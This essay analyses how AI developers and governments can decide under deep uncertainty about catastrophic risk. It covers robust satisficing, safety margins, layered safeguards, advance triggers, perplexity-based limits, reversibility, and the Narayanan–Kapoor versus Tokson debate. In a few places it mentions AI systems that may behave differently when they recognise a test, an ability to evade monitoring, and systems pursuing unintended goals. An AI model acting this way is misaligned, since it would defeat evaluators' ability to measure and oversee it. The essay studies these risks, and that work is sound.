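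According to Sniedovich's *The Mobile Radius of Stability Theorem*, Ben-Haim maintained in a 2010 book that his measure of robustness differs from maxmin. The two do differ in practice, because a developer using maxmin must first decide how bad the risk could be, whereas one using info-gap theory sets no limit and calculates how much risk each option can tolerate. But each step of the info-gap calculation is still a worst-case analysis, and Ben-Haim's reply does not answer the complaint about locality.

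### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

RDM and info-gap theory share the idea of robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does well enough over a wide range of models instead of the best option under one. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether this is a sound rule for long-term policy, concentrating on RDM. They find its main appeal in the worry that a policy that is best under one set of probabilities could be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't exclude. They also think that maxmin gives too much weight to the most pessimistic set of probabilities and neglects the moderate ones.

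Their first challenge concerns the phrase "a wide range". The original version of release with safeguards succeeds in five of the developer's six futures. If the developer treats this as strong support, it seems to be giving each future a probability of one sixth, even though it chose this method because it could not justify any probabilities. The count also shares a weakness of equal weights, since it changes with how the developer divides the futures.

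The method's history strengthens the suspicion. RDM researchers drew on Martin Starr's domain criterion, which gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and favours the option that is best under the largest number of them. But as Savage pointed out, someone who puts probabilities on assignments of probability can average the two levels into a single probability for each event, and is then back to using expected utility.

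Mogensen and Thorstad offer the reply, on the method's behalf, that when evidence is vague, the reasonable response may be a set of probability assignments, none of which is the correct one. The share of the set that favours an option would then not be the probability of anything. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because RDM researchers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply fails if the developer counts futures instead of probability assignments, because exactly one future will happen.

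It may be better not to count the futures at all. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) argues that a main contribution of these methods is to help people set up a decision, for example by showing which options to consider and which futures to tell apart. On this view, the developer's analysis is useful because it shows that the plan fails if the risk is high and the safeguards are weak. The developer can look for evidence about that combination without giving all six futures equal weight. This answers the challenge only by leaving the final choice to some other rule or to judgement.

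### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge is to explain why a decision-maker should want an option that is good enough in many futures rather than one that is best in many. RDM researchers cite Herbert Simon, who recommended stopping a search at the first satisfactory option because further searching takes time and other resources. That reason does not apply when all the options are already known, as they are for the developer, which knows what its three options are worth under each model.

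Satisficing can also permit a clearly worse option. If "good enough" means a value of at least 0, both holding back and release with safeguards pass under Models A, B and C. The rule therefore permits either, even though release with safeguards is better under all three. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using the rule only as a first test, then using other grounds to choose among the options that pass.

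They find a more interesting defence in voting theory, treating each reasonable assignment of probabilities as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, as in most elections. If 60% prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combination wins. But if the combination is offered in two versions, its supporters may split 30–30 and the tax wins, although no voter has changed their mind about the tax. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. Supporters of the combination could approve both versions, and one of them would still win.

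This works only if the standard for approval is fixed. RDM researchers usually define a good result as one with low regret, and regret depends on the other options. With Model D on the list, holding back passes a regret limit of 10 until the engineer mentions the more powerful version, and then fails. RDM researchers defend their definition by saying that officials want choices that will not look foolish later beside the alternatives they had. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is more important that adding an option should not reverse a verdict, especially where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. A climate disaster that makes the planet uninhabitable is a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it and no option would therefore have high regret.

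They draw no firm conclusion. Both challenges have possible answers, but these require changes to the usual form of RDM. They think the strongest remaining obstacle is that some other voting method, with no standard of "good enough", might be better still. They also note that RDM is too new to have a record of success with policies whose effects take generations to appear.

A fixed standard seems right for the developer, but the info-gap example shows how much power it gives to whoever sets the standard. It is easiest to defend if it comes from outside the analysis, as the limit on aircraft failures does, but AI developers have no such limit to adopt.

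### Proposals for AI governance

To apply these methods to AI, analysts would use exploratory modelling, working out the consequences of many sets of assumptions without treating any one set as a forecast. *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an essay based on a 2022 talk, introduced the approach to policy researchers. A follow-up proposed simulating the governments, companies and users that shape AI governance. In a discussion of the essay, a defender of the approach granted that deciding which scenarios are plausible takes some judgement.

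In June, Drescher (2026) proposed in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* building a model to generate tens of thousands of scenarios, so that policy organisations could find where their plans fail. One scenario might combine a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories and a Dutch government unwilling to restrict exports of chip-making machines. Drescher knew of nobody doing such work for AI governance. Two months later, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommended RDM to governments deciding which emergency capabilities to fund. It favours capabilities that would be valuable in many futures, along with cheap protection against the most severe ones.

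Nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of an AI policy. RAND has run crisis exercises about artificial general intelligence, and Girven describes 52 sessions that used nine scenarios. In each session, officials, researchers and company leaders spent two hours deciding how to respond. Such exercises can reveal options a modeller would not have thought of, but 52 sessions are too few to show where a policy fails across thousands of combinations.

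*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a completed simulation on the narrower question of how much authority an organisation should give an AI system. It tests several rules with AI whose performance is poor, erratic, improving or reliable. The proposed rule reduced the AI's authority as the evidence got worse and could restore it later. However, the study uses Bayesian updating instead of RDM, and the researchers created all the conditions themselves. It shows that a rule for governing AI can be stress-tested, but gives little information about catastrophic risk.

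Robalino and Lempert could discard any setting of their climate model that failed to reproduce the energy market of 1995. A full study of AI governance could check its model in the same way against records of investment, adoption and misuse, but no record exists for the step from misuse or loss of control to catastrophe. The range of plausible settings for that step would stay very wide, and a policy that passed in all of them might be hard to find. Drescher warns that if many organisations adapt the same basic model, their plans may all fail together in a situation the model leaves out.

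## Safeguards that do not depend on one threat model

A developer whose safeguards all rest on one threat model has the same weakness as a group of organisations that all plan with one. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combines estimates of probability with fixed requirements meant to rule out unacceptable failures. Nobody can yet guarantee that leading AI systems will avoid such failures, because developers train them on data instead of designing them part by part, and so have no blueprint for predicting their behaviour.

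Developers can still copy other engineering habits by leaving safety margins, using several layers of protection, deciding in advance which evidence will change the plan, and preferring steps they can undo. Each habit protects against different errors in a threat model, but some errors get past all of them.

### Acting before the danger threshold

A margin is the gap between the level of capability at which a developer acts and the level it considers dangerous. It allows for errors of degree, such as progress that outruns a forecast or a test that scores a system too low. Suppose the developer measures capability by time horizon. L is the number of months that can pass between a test and the day new safeguards start working, D is the doubling time of the horizon, and s is the standard error of the test, counted in doublings. A developer that accepts a 5% chance of acting too late should act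 this many doublings below the danger level:

margin = L/D + 1.64s

L/D is the growth during the delay. The 1.64 comes from the normal distribution, in which an error exceeds 1.64 standard deviations in a given direction 5% of the time.

The doubling time is hard to estimate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI systems, estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer systems then outpaced that estimate too. If L is six months and s is one doubling, a developer using the November estimate would act when the horizon is still 5.3 times shorter than the dangerous one, and a developer using the February estimate would act when it is 7.6 times shorter. If the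 February estimate was right, a developer that kept the November margin would have had a 13% chance of acting too late instead of 5%. If the doubling time were three months, the chance would be 35%.

Expected utility alone justifies a smaller margin. The developer in the running example should hold back if p is above 8%. Suppose the true p is equally likely to be half or double the developer's best guess. The average is then 1.25 times the guess, so the developer should hold back once the guess passes 6.4%. If the risk would also double before the developer could withdraw the system, the limit falls to 3.2%. A stricter limit reflects a special aversion to being late. Holding back at a guess of 3.2% forgoes 4.8 in expected utility if the guess is correct and the risk does not grow.

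### A test that should have lasted the year

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no system released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

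On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI systems had solved Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A developer that had planned to act when a system solved half of its runs would have had no warning, because the success rate went from none of the runs to all of them between one system and the next. A margin requires a measure with intermediate values, such as the number of the 32 steps each system completed, which AISI also counted in the April test. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, so anyone tracking the steps could see that systems were getting closer to full success.

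The Zero Energy result may also be wrong in either direction. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons why it may overstate the danger to real companies. A setup error gave the systems a better starting position than AISI intended, nobody was defending the network, and AISI had switched off the systems' own safeguards. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the systems can do more than it saw. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a more limited improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any at the "Elite" level.

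OpenAI acts on such mixed evidence by strengthening safeguards when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Under its safety framework, a system reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that the system's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, and it scaled up its safeguard testing and security controls to match. This rule provides a safety margin without requiring a probability estimate. Stronger safeguards apply earlier when tests can exclude less, so a developer that wants to avoid them has a reason to test better. But "cannot rule out" could describe a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and a test bad enough to exclude nothing would put every system in the highest category. The developer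 therefore still needs to decide how much doubt should trigger the stronger safeguards.

No margin in cyber capability, however large, protects against a danger that comes from some other ability.

### Layers and shared causes

Using several safeguards protects a developer that has overestimated one of them. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But safeguards can share causes of failure, just as the stages of an attack can share causes of success. Let c be the chance that a shared cause defeats every layer, q the chance that a layer fails for reasons of its own, and n the number of layers:

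P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

If q is 10% and c is 2%, three layers fail together about 2.1% of the time, 21 times as often as under independence. (If each layer's 10% already includes the shared cause, q is 8.2% and the answer is still about 2.1%.)

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
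| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

With three layers in place, the developer gains little from a fourth. Under Model C, where p is 5%, a fourth layer would reduce the expected loss by 0.04, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it by 0.5. The developer first has to notice the shared cause, and testing the layers separately won't reveal it. If it tests all three together against 100 realistic attempts, it has an 88% chance of seeing at least one get through. If the layers failed independently, that chance would be about 10%, so even a single joint failure is a strong hint of a shared cause.

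The AI system itself is a common source of shared failure. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that many applications now rely on a few underlying systems, so one defect can appear in all of them. Systems with similar designs can also be vulnerable to the same type of attack. A developer that uses three closely related AI systems, one to do a job, one to check the work and one to review the checks, may therefore have fewer than three independent layers.

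Layered safeguards can also depend on the same information. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds stricter refusals and broader monitoring for users it considers high-risk. Both depend on its judgement of the user, so one mistaken judgement could weaken both.

Some shared causes of failure go unnoticed for decades. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*, a Greek news report, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Two systems that different firms built and maintain could look like separate layers but rely on the same mathematics. The companies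 are moving their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027. These standards rest on different mathematical principles, so they make a better second layer than another copy of the old method.

All of a developer's safeguards protect only the systems that the developer controls. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects systems with cyber abilities like Astra's to become available during 2027 as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Attackers who use such a system would not face the original developer's safeguards. Haigh bases the date on AISI's estimate that open-weight systems lag the leaders by four to six months. The date is uncertain, because AISI has cautioned that an earlier estimate of the lag did not predict whether open systems would match the latest jumps.

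Haigh therefore advises companies to protect their own networks by removing unnecessary connections to the internet, installing security fixes within hours, keeping tested backups and practising their response to a break-in. As Help Net Security relays it, much of this advice would help against "any capable attacker (human or AI-assisted)". Someone who thinks the threat from AI is exaggerated could accept most of it, since criminals without AI also exploit slow repairs and missing backups. At least for cyberattacks, these measures come closer to a safeguard that works under every threat model than anything a developer can do alone.

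### The safeguard that looks best

A developer that tests several safeguards and picks the one with the best result will usually be disappointed, even if every test is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three safeguards are equally good and each test has an independent standard normal error. Each error averages zero, but the developer picks the safeguard with the most favorable error, which averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 standard deviations. With ten safeguards, the average overestimate rises to about 1.54 standard deviations.

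In the running example, suppose the three safeguards each actually remove 84% of the danger and the tests have a standard error of 7 percentage points. The highest of the three scores will then average about 90%, the figure the developer has assumed all along. Under Model C, releasing with a safeguard that removes only 84% is no better than holding back, so the whole apparent advantage of releasing could come from choosing the best of three results.

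Smith and Winkler's correction treats each result as a noisy measurement and moves it towards what the developer would have expected before the test:

corrected estimate = m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (result − m)

Here m is the average for safeguards of this kind, τ is how much their true quality varies, and σ is the standard error of the test. If m is 84% and σ is 7 points, a result of 90% becomes 87% when τ is 7 points and 85.2% when τ is 3.5 points. The correction can also change how safeguards rank. With m still at 84% and τ at 7 points, a safeguard that scored 91% on a test with a standard error of 10 points falls to 86.3%, while one that scored 88% on a test with a standard error of 2 points falls only to 87.7%.

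If m and τ are right, the developer should expect no disappointment on average after the correction. But the earlier problem with priors applies here too, because few developers have a long record of similar safeguards from which to estimate m and τ. A simpler remedy is to test the chosen safeguard again and use only the new result. Luck in the first test doesn't affect the second, so the developer needs no prior. Neither remedy corrects an error that every test repeats.

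### Triggers set in advance

A trigger is a rule that links a measurement to an action before anyone knows the result. In adaptive planning, planners choose a policy for now, list the signs that its assumptions are failing, and agree on what they will do if those signs appear. This protects against treating today's best model as permanent and makes it harder to explain away bad news once a launch date is near.

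AI companies' safety policies have the same if-then form. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test a model's capabilities and require stronger safeguards when those capabilities reach set levels. The policies Mengesha reviewed specified who decides and what they must document, and committed the companies to halting or withholding deployment if the required safeguards were missing. But the policies treated each kind of harm separately. No trigger covered a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory, for example, or psychological harm that builds up slowly among vulnerable users. Anthropic also noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them, an exception that can weaken the rule when competition makes it most useful.

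A trigger has to allow for signals that arrive late. Suppose the developer has raised its estimate of p to 4%, as in the updated breakdown of Model B. It should then withdraw the system if the safeguards remove less than 80% of the danger. They remove 90% now, but attackers adapt and the figure falls by 5 points a month. If the developer tests every three months, the figure can fall by 15 points between tests, so the trigger would have to be 95%, and the safeguards would already be below it at release. With monthly tests, the trigger can be 85%. If the decline is this fast, the developer has to test more often, because a larger margin would rule out the release.

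Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed signals let harm accumulate unseen. Suppose two measurements each miss 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If the developer acts when either measurement flags a system, it will miss only 4% of dangerous systems but wrongly flag 19% of safe ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless delay does.

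If a signal arrives after the harm has begun, the developer needs a plan for limiting the damage. Mengesha thinks company policies concentrate on prevention and neglect this. He proposes a public registry of scenarios, in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. The registry would probably help with emergencies that resemble its scenarios. In other emergencies, it would help mainly because the people involved would already know one another's plans and how to reach one another.

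Precise triggers may also be too rigid to handle surprises. Kolt and colleagues observe that leading governance frameworks allow for revision but do not specify what information would prompt it. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since no detailed rule can anticipate every contingency. A reasonable compromise is to fix the date of each review and the minimum response to known warning signs, while leaving officials free to do more.

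### Perplexity as a general trigger

Triggers tied to particular harms cannot respond to a harm that nobody has listed. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that needs no such list. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to set common limits using perplexity along with other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

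loss = −(1/N) Σ ln P(token)

The sum runs over the N tokens of the text, and P is the probability the system gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a system that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises the evidence behind the proposal. GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91, was the first OpenAI system to benefit much from step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. The best argument for a general measure is that, if abilities tend to appear without warning as the loss falls, a limit on the loss might stop developers before they reach a danger that no threat model includes.

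Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises the loss as a research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that the loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. One is that it measures only pretraining, when a system learns to predict text, and misses what the system gains from reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for doing tasks well. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's comparison, which uses Anthropic's version of an index of general capability.

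| OpenAI system | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable system. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses such gains. These gains can also continue for years. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its systems improved greatly.

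凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's other objections, which concern how developers would respond to the limit. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the system, at almost no cost. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce systems that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

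These objections are convincing against a limit that uses the loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan also wants several measures, including capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The loss would be a useful addition because its weaknesses differ from theirs. A capability test may miss an ability that nobody thought to test, and a system that recognises the test may behave differently. Neither problem should affect the loss much, since it is calculated from the system's predictions of ordinary text. A limit that applied whenever the loss or a capability score crossed a threshold would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. It would also reduce the incentive to shift effort into reinforcement learning, though not the incentive to manipulate the numbers.

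Nobody knows at what loss to set the limit. Pachocki admits that the loss at which each ability appeared was not obvious beforehand, so a developer can't calculate a margin from a danger level as it could with time horizons. A somewhat arbitrary limit might still help developers cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay, even if they wanted the group to succeed. With an agreed limit, each company would know what it had to do and could check whether the others had done it, even though the real danger would remain uncertain. Companies can compare losses measured on the same text with the same division into tokens, as Microsoft did when it used OpenAI's text and tokens to report a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base. Losses measured on different text or tokens are much harder to compare.

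### Steps that a developer can undo

Even a well-chosen limit will sometimes be wrong, and a mistake does less harm if the developer can undo it. Whether the developer should wait and learn more before release depends on what it might discover. With equal weights on Models A, B and C and safeguards that are certain to remove 90% of the danger, release with safeguards has an expected value of 6.0. Learning which model is right would raise this only to 6.3, because safeguards are the best option or close to it under all three. The developer shouldn't accept a delay that lowers the expected value by more than about 0.4.

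Waiting is worth more if the safeguards are equally likely to remove 90% or 50% of the danger. Release with safeguards is then worth 1.9. If the developer could learn the strength of the safeguards first, and hold back if they were weak, the value would rise to 3.0. Learning p first would raise it to 4.7, but the developer has no quick way to do that. It can test its safeguards, and should do so if the test and the delay together would reduce the value by less than 1.1.

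A release that the developer can withdraw captures most of this benefit without a delay. Suppose the developer learns how strong the safeguards are after a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the danger have arrived, and withdraws the system if they are weak. The release is then worth 2.9, against 1.9 for one it can't withdraw. This advantage depends on the danger arriving gradually. If half the danger arrived with the first tenth of the benefits, withdrawal would no longer be worthwhile, because the remaining benefits would exceed the remaining expected loss. Reversible steps therefore protect against errors that become apparent before most of the harm is done, but offer little protection against a system that causes a catastrophe in its first week.

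Publishing a system's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step, since the developer can't recall the copies. A developer that offers the system only through its own service can still change the safeguards, shut the service down, or publish the weights later.

Delaying the training of a system is easy to reverse. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next flagship system by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and that Amodei would extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory. If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, six weeks is about 0.3 of a doubling, so the delay itself adds little margin,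 and continuing smaller experiments will offset part of it. The benefit depends mostly on what the engineers accomplish in the meantime.

For governments, waiting for more evidence can be the irreversible choice. Kolt and colleagues compare AI rules to border closures in a pandemic, which work best before anyone knows how bad the disease is and may achieve nothing once it has spread. The case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves, because the intervention would come too late to help. A government that makes a developer wait six months to publish a powerful system's weights can lift the rule if tests show little danger. But if the developer publishes the weights while the government is waiting for the tests, the government has no comparable way to reverse the publication.

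## Whether any AI policy is robust to disagreement about the risk

The developer can act on its own rough estimate of the danger, but a government that orders it to add safeguards or wait is using its power over people who may think the danger is imaginary. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, that no existing estimate of existential risk can justify such orders. They do not object to companies using these estimates privately.

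### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Their argument starts from the quality of the evidence. To convince a sceptic, a forecaster can point to a record of similar events, as car insurers do. Astronomers can also rely on a theory, because they know how the frequency of asteroid impacts falls as asteroids get larger. Human extinction caused by AI has no such record or theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement, and their judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to show on the published graph.

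Forecasters' track records don't help much, because overstating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score under the usual rules. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the exact probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If both answered the same questions, it would take roughly 100,000 forecasts to be 95% sure of ranking them correctly under a common scoring rule. With different questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million, but that overstates the difficulty of comparing them. If every shared question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, but nobody can collect even that many settled questions about catastrophes.

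Some people suspect that forecasters' estimates of existential risk from AI are too high, since people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The size of the error matters because, with billions of lives at risk, a 1% chance of catastrophe could justify stopping AI development, but a 0.01% chance might not, and nobody can rule out the lower figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a legitimate government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on publishing the weights of AI systems, for example, would burden everyone who wanted to use them, and the government would owe those people a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use estimates of existential risk to justify restricting AI development, and should instead choose policies that suit a range of estimates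 and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops this position. It predicts that AI will change society as profoundly as electricity did, but gradually and under human control. Under its test, which is slightly weaker than the earlier one, a policy should help, or at least do no harm, if the policy's key assumptions turn out to be wrong. The paper favours resilience, the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. It opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, because that would make everyone depend on a few systems that could share the same flaws.

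*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) explains which policies need an unusually strong justification. A policy is more "extraordinary" if it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The paper accepts that testing systems before release could give defenders time to prepare, but argues that rivals will match any new capability within months. It therefore recommends that governments put most of their effort into measures such as protecting hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The paper acknowledges that the US government has done little of this so far, which seriously weakens its argument because resilience can't replace restrictions if nobody pays for it.

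### Can a government avoid estimating the risk?

Defenders of forecasting reply that "negligible" is also an estimate, only vaguer. Numbers let people see how much they disagree and whether new evidence has changed their views. Forecasters had no close precedent for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, yet they raised their estimates in the weeks before it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that troop movements gave those forecasters a kind of evidence that nobody has about extinction. The defence therefore works better for the early steps of a threat model than for the last one.

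The objection that a policy can't suit "a range of estimates" is harder to answer when no one has said what the range is. If the range includes zero, the lowest estimate is enough to rule out a policy. In the running example, release with safeguards is worth 2 less than immediate release if there is no risk, so a government following Narayanan and Kapoor's test could not require safeguards, even though they are worth 7 more at a risk of 1%. Fire insurance would fail the same test, because it wastes money on a house that can't burn. Maxmin has the opposite fault, since it can reject a policy based on the highest estimate alone. In a comment on the essay at AI as Normal Technology, one reader asked why a policy should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

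In the essay's conclusion, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The same reader questioned how they can be confident about what would raise that risk if nobody can estimate it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial defence, because people can know which way something pushes a risk without knowing how large the risk is. An engineer knows that rust weakens a bridge even if nobody can say when the bridge will fall. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason of this kind when they point out that computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. But they also write in their 2025 essay that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size, and that must apply to their own prediction too.

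One recommendation in "AI as Normal Technology" also fails the paper's own test. The paper advises governments to cautiously promote competition and open models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It adds that governments should be ready to change course, but they can't recall model weights once they are published. A 2025 guide by the same writers says that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong. That is a strong reason to check what their policies would do if their view of AI is false.

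### The precautionary argument

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) agrees that nobody can measure the risk precisely but concludes that governments should regulate anyway, as they do with pandemics and climate change. Tokson recommends a "maximin" strategy of choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. The strategy applies when the probabilities are uncertain, the technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and regulation would meaningfully reduce that risk.

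To show that the risk is nontrivial, Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more. The 2022 tournament gives weaker support, because its median AI expert said 3%. Still, few people would call 3% trivial. Tokson also thinks the past is a better guide than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step from how AI came to surpass people at narrow tasks, how often AI systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, and how often capable species have driven others to extinction, then multiply the probabilities. These precedents make each step believable, but forecasters could reasonably choose different precedents.

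Taken literally, Tokson's strategy supports bans but not milder rules. The worst outcome is −990 for immediate release, −992 for release with safeguards and 0 for holding back. Someone who compares worst outcomes would therefore hold the system back or, if that were impossible, release it without safeguards, since they make the worst outcome slightly worse. But Tokson supports basic safety requirements like those in SB 1047, a bill that California was considering in 2024. To defend such requirements, a government has to compare expected utilities under the worst model instead, as maxmin does in the running example. It then needs a list of models with probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute every figure on the list.

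Critics of precaution say it ignores the losses regulation can cause. Another reader of the 2024 essay complained that nobody seemed to count what society might lose by restricting or stopping AI. Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it blocked probably outweighed the harms it prevented. But a government can't apply that exception without estimating both, so it still needs rough probabilities. The worst case under delay can also be terrible, for example if slower AI research postponed a defence against a pandemic.

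### Plans for short and long timelines

A similar dispute followed AI 2027. After criticising the forecasts, titotal advised people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that could backfire badly if they turned out to be wrong. The advice is attractive because people can follow it without knowing whose forecast is right.

One reply is that inaction is also a bet, because a person who carries on as usual is relying on AI to change the world slowly. People who expect rapid change might save more, postpone a degree or move into AI safety work, and most could recover from these choices if AI progress turned out to be slow. Another part of the reply is that AI governance may have no robust plan. Someone who wants to influence policy should work with the politicians now in office if AI will match human abilities within a few years, but would do better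 to spend the first ten years building expertise if it will take 30.

When the best plans diverge like this, even rough evidence can matter a great deal. Suppose a unit of short-timeline work is worth 3 if powerful AI arrives soon, a unit of long-timeline work is worth 1 if it arrives late, and each is worth nothing otherwise. Someone who splits their effort evenly gets half the best possible result in either case. On average, they would do better to put everything into short-timeline work if the chance of an early arrival is above 25%, and everything into long-timeline work if it is below, so a forecast that moves the chance from 20% to 30% reverses the plan.

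This all-or-nothing result assumes that each unit of effort achieves as much as the one before. If quadrupling the effort only doubles the result, the best share for short-timeline work rises from 36% to 62% when the chance of short timelines rises from 20% to 30%. The forecast still matters, but a mixture is best in both cases. The reply assumes that so few people work on AI governance that returns have hardly begun to diminish. That may be true, and a single person has only one career to plan. But a government can pay for both kinds of work, so titotal's advice suits public spending better than careers. It helps less with decisions that can't be split, such as whether to permit a particular release.

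### Burden of proof, errors and compromise

Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who call for restrictions must justify their risk estimates and answer the suspicion that those estimates are too high. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions. Tokson objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate a great many existing laws.

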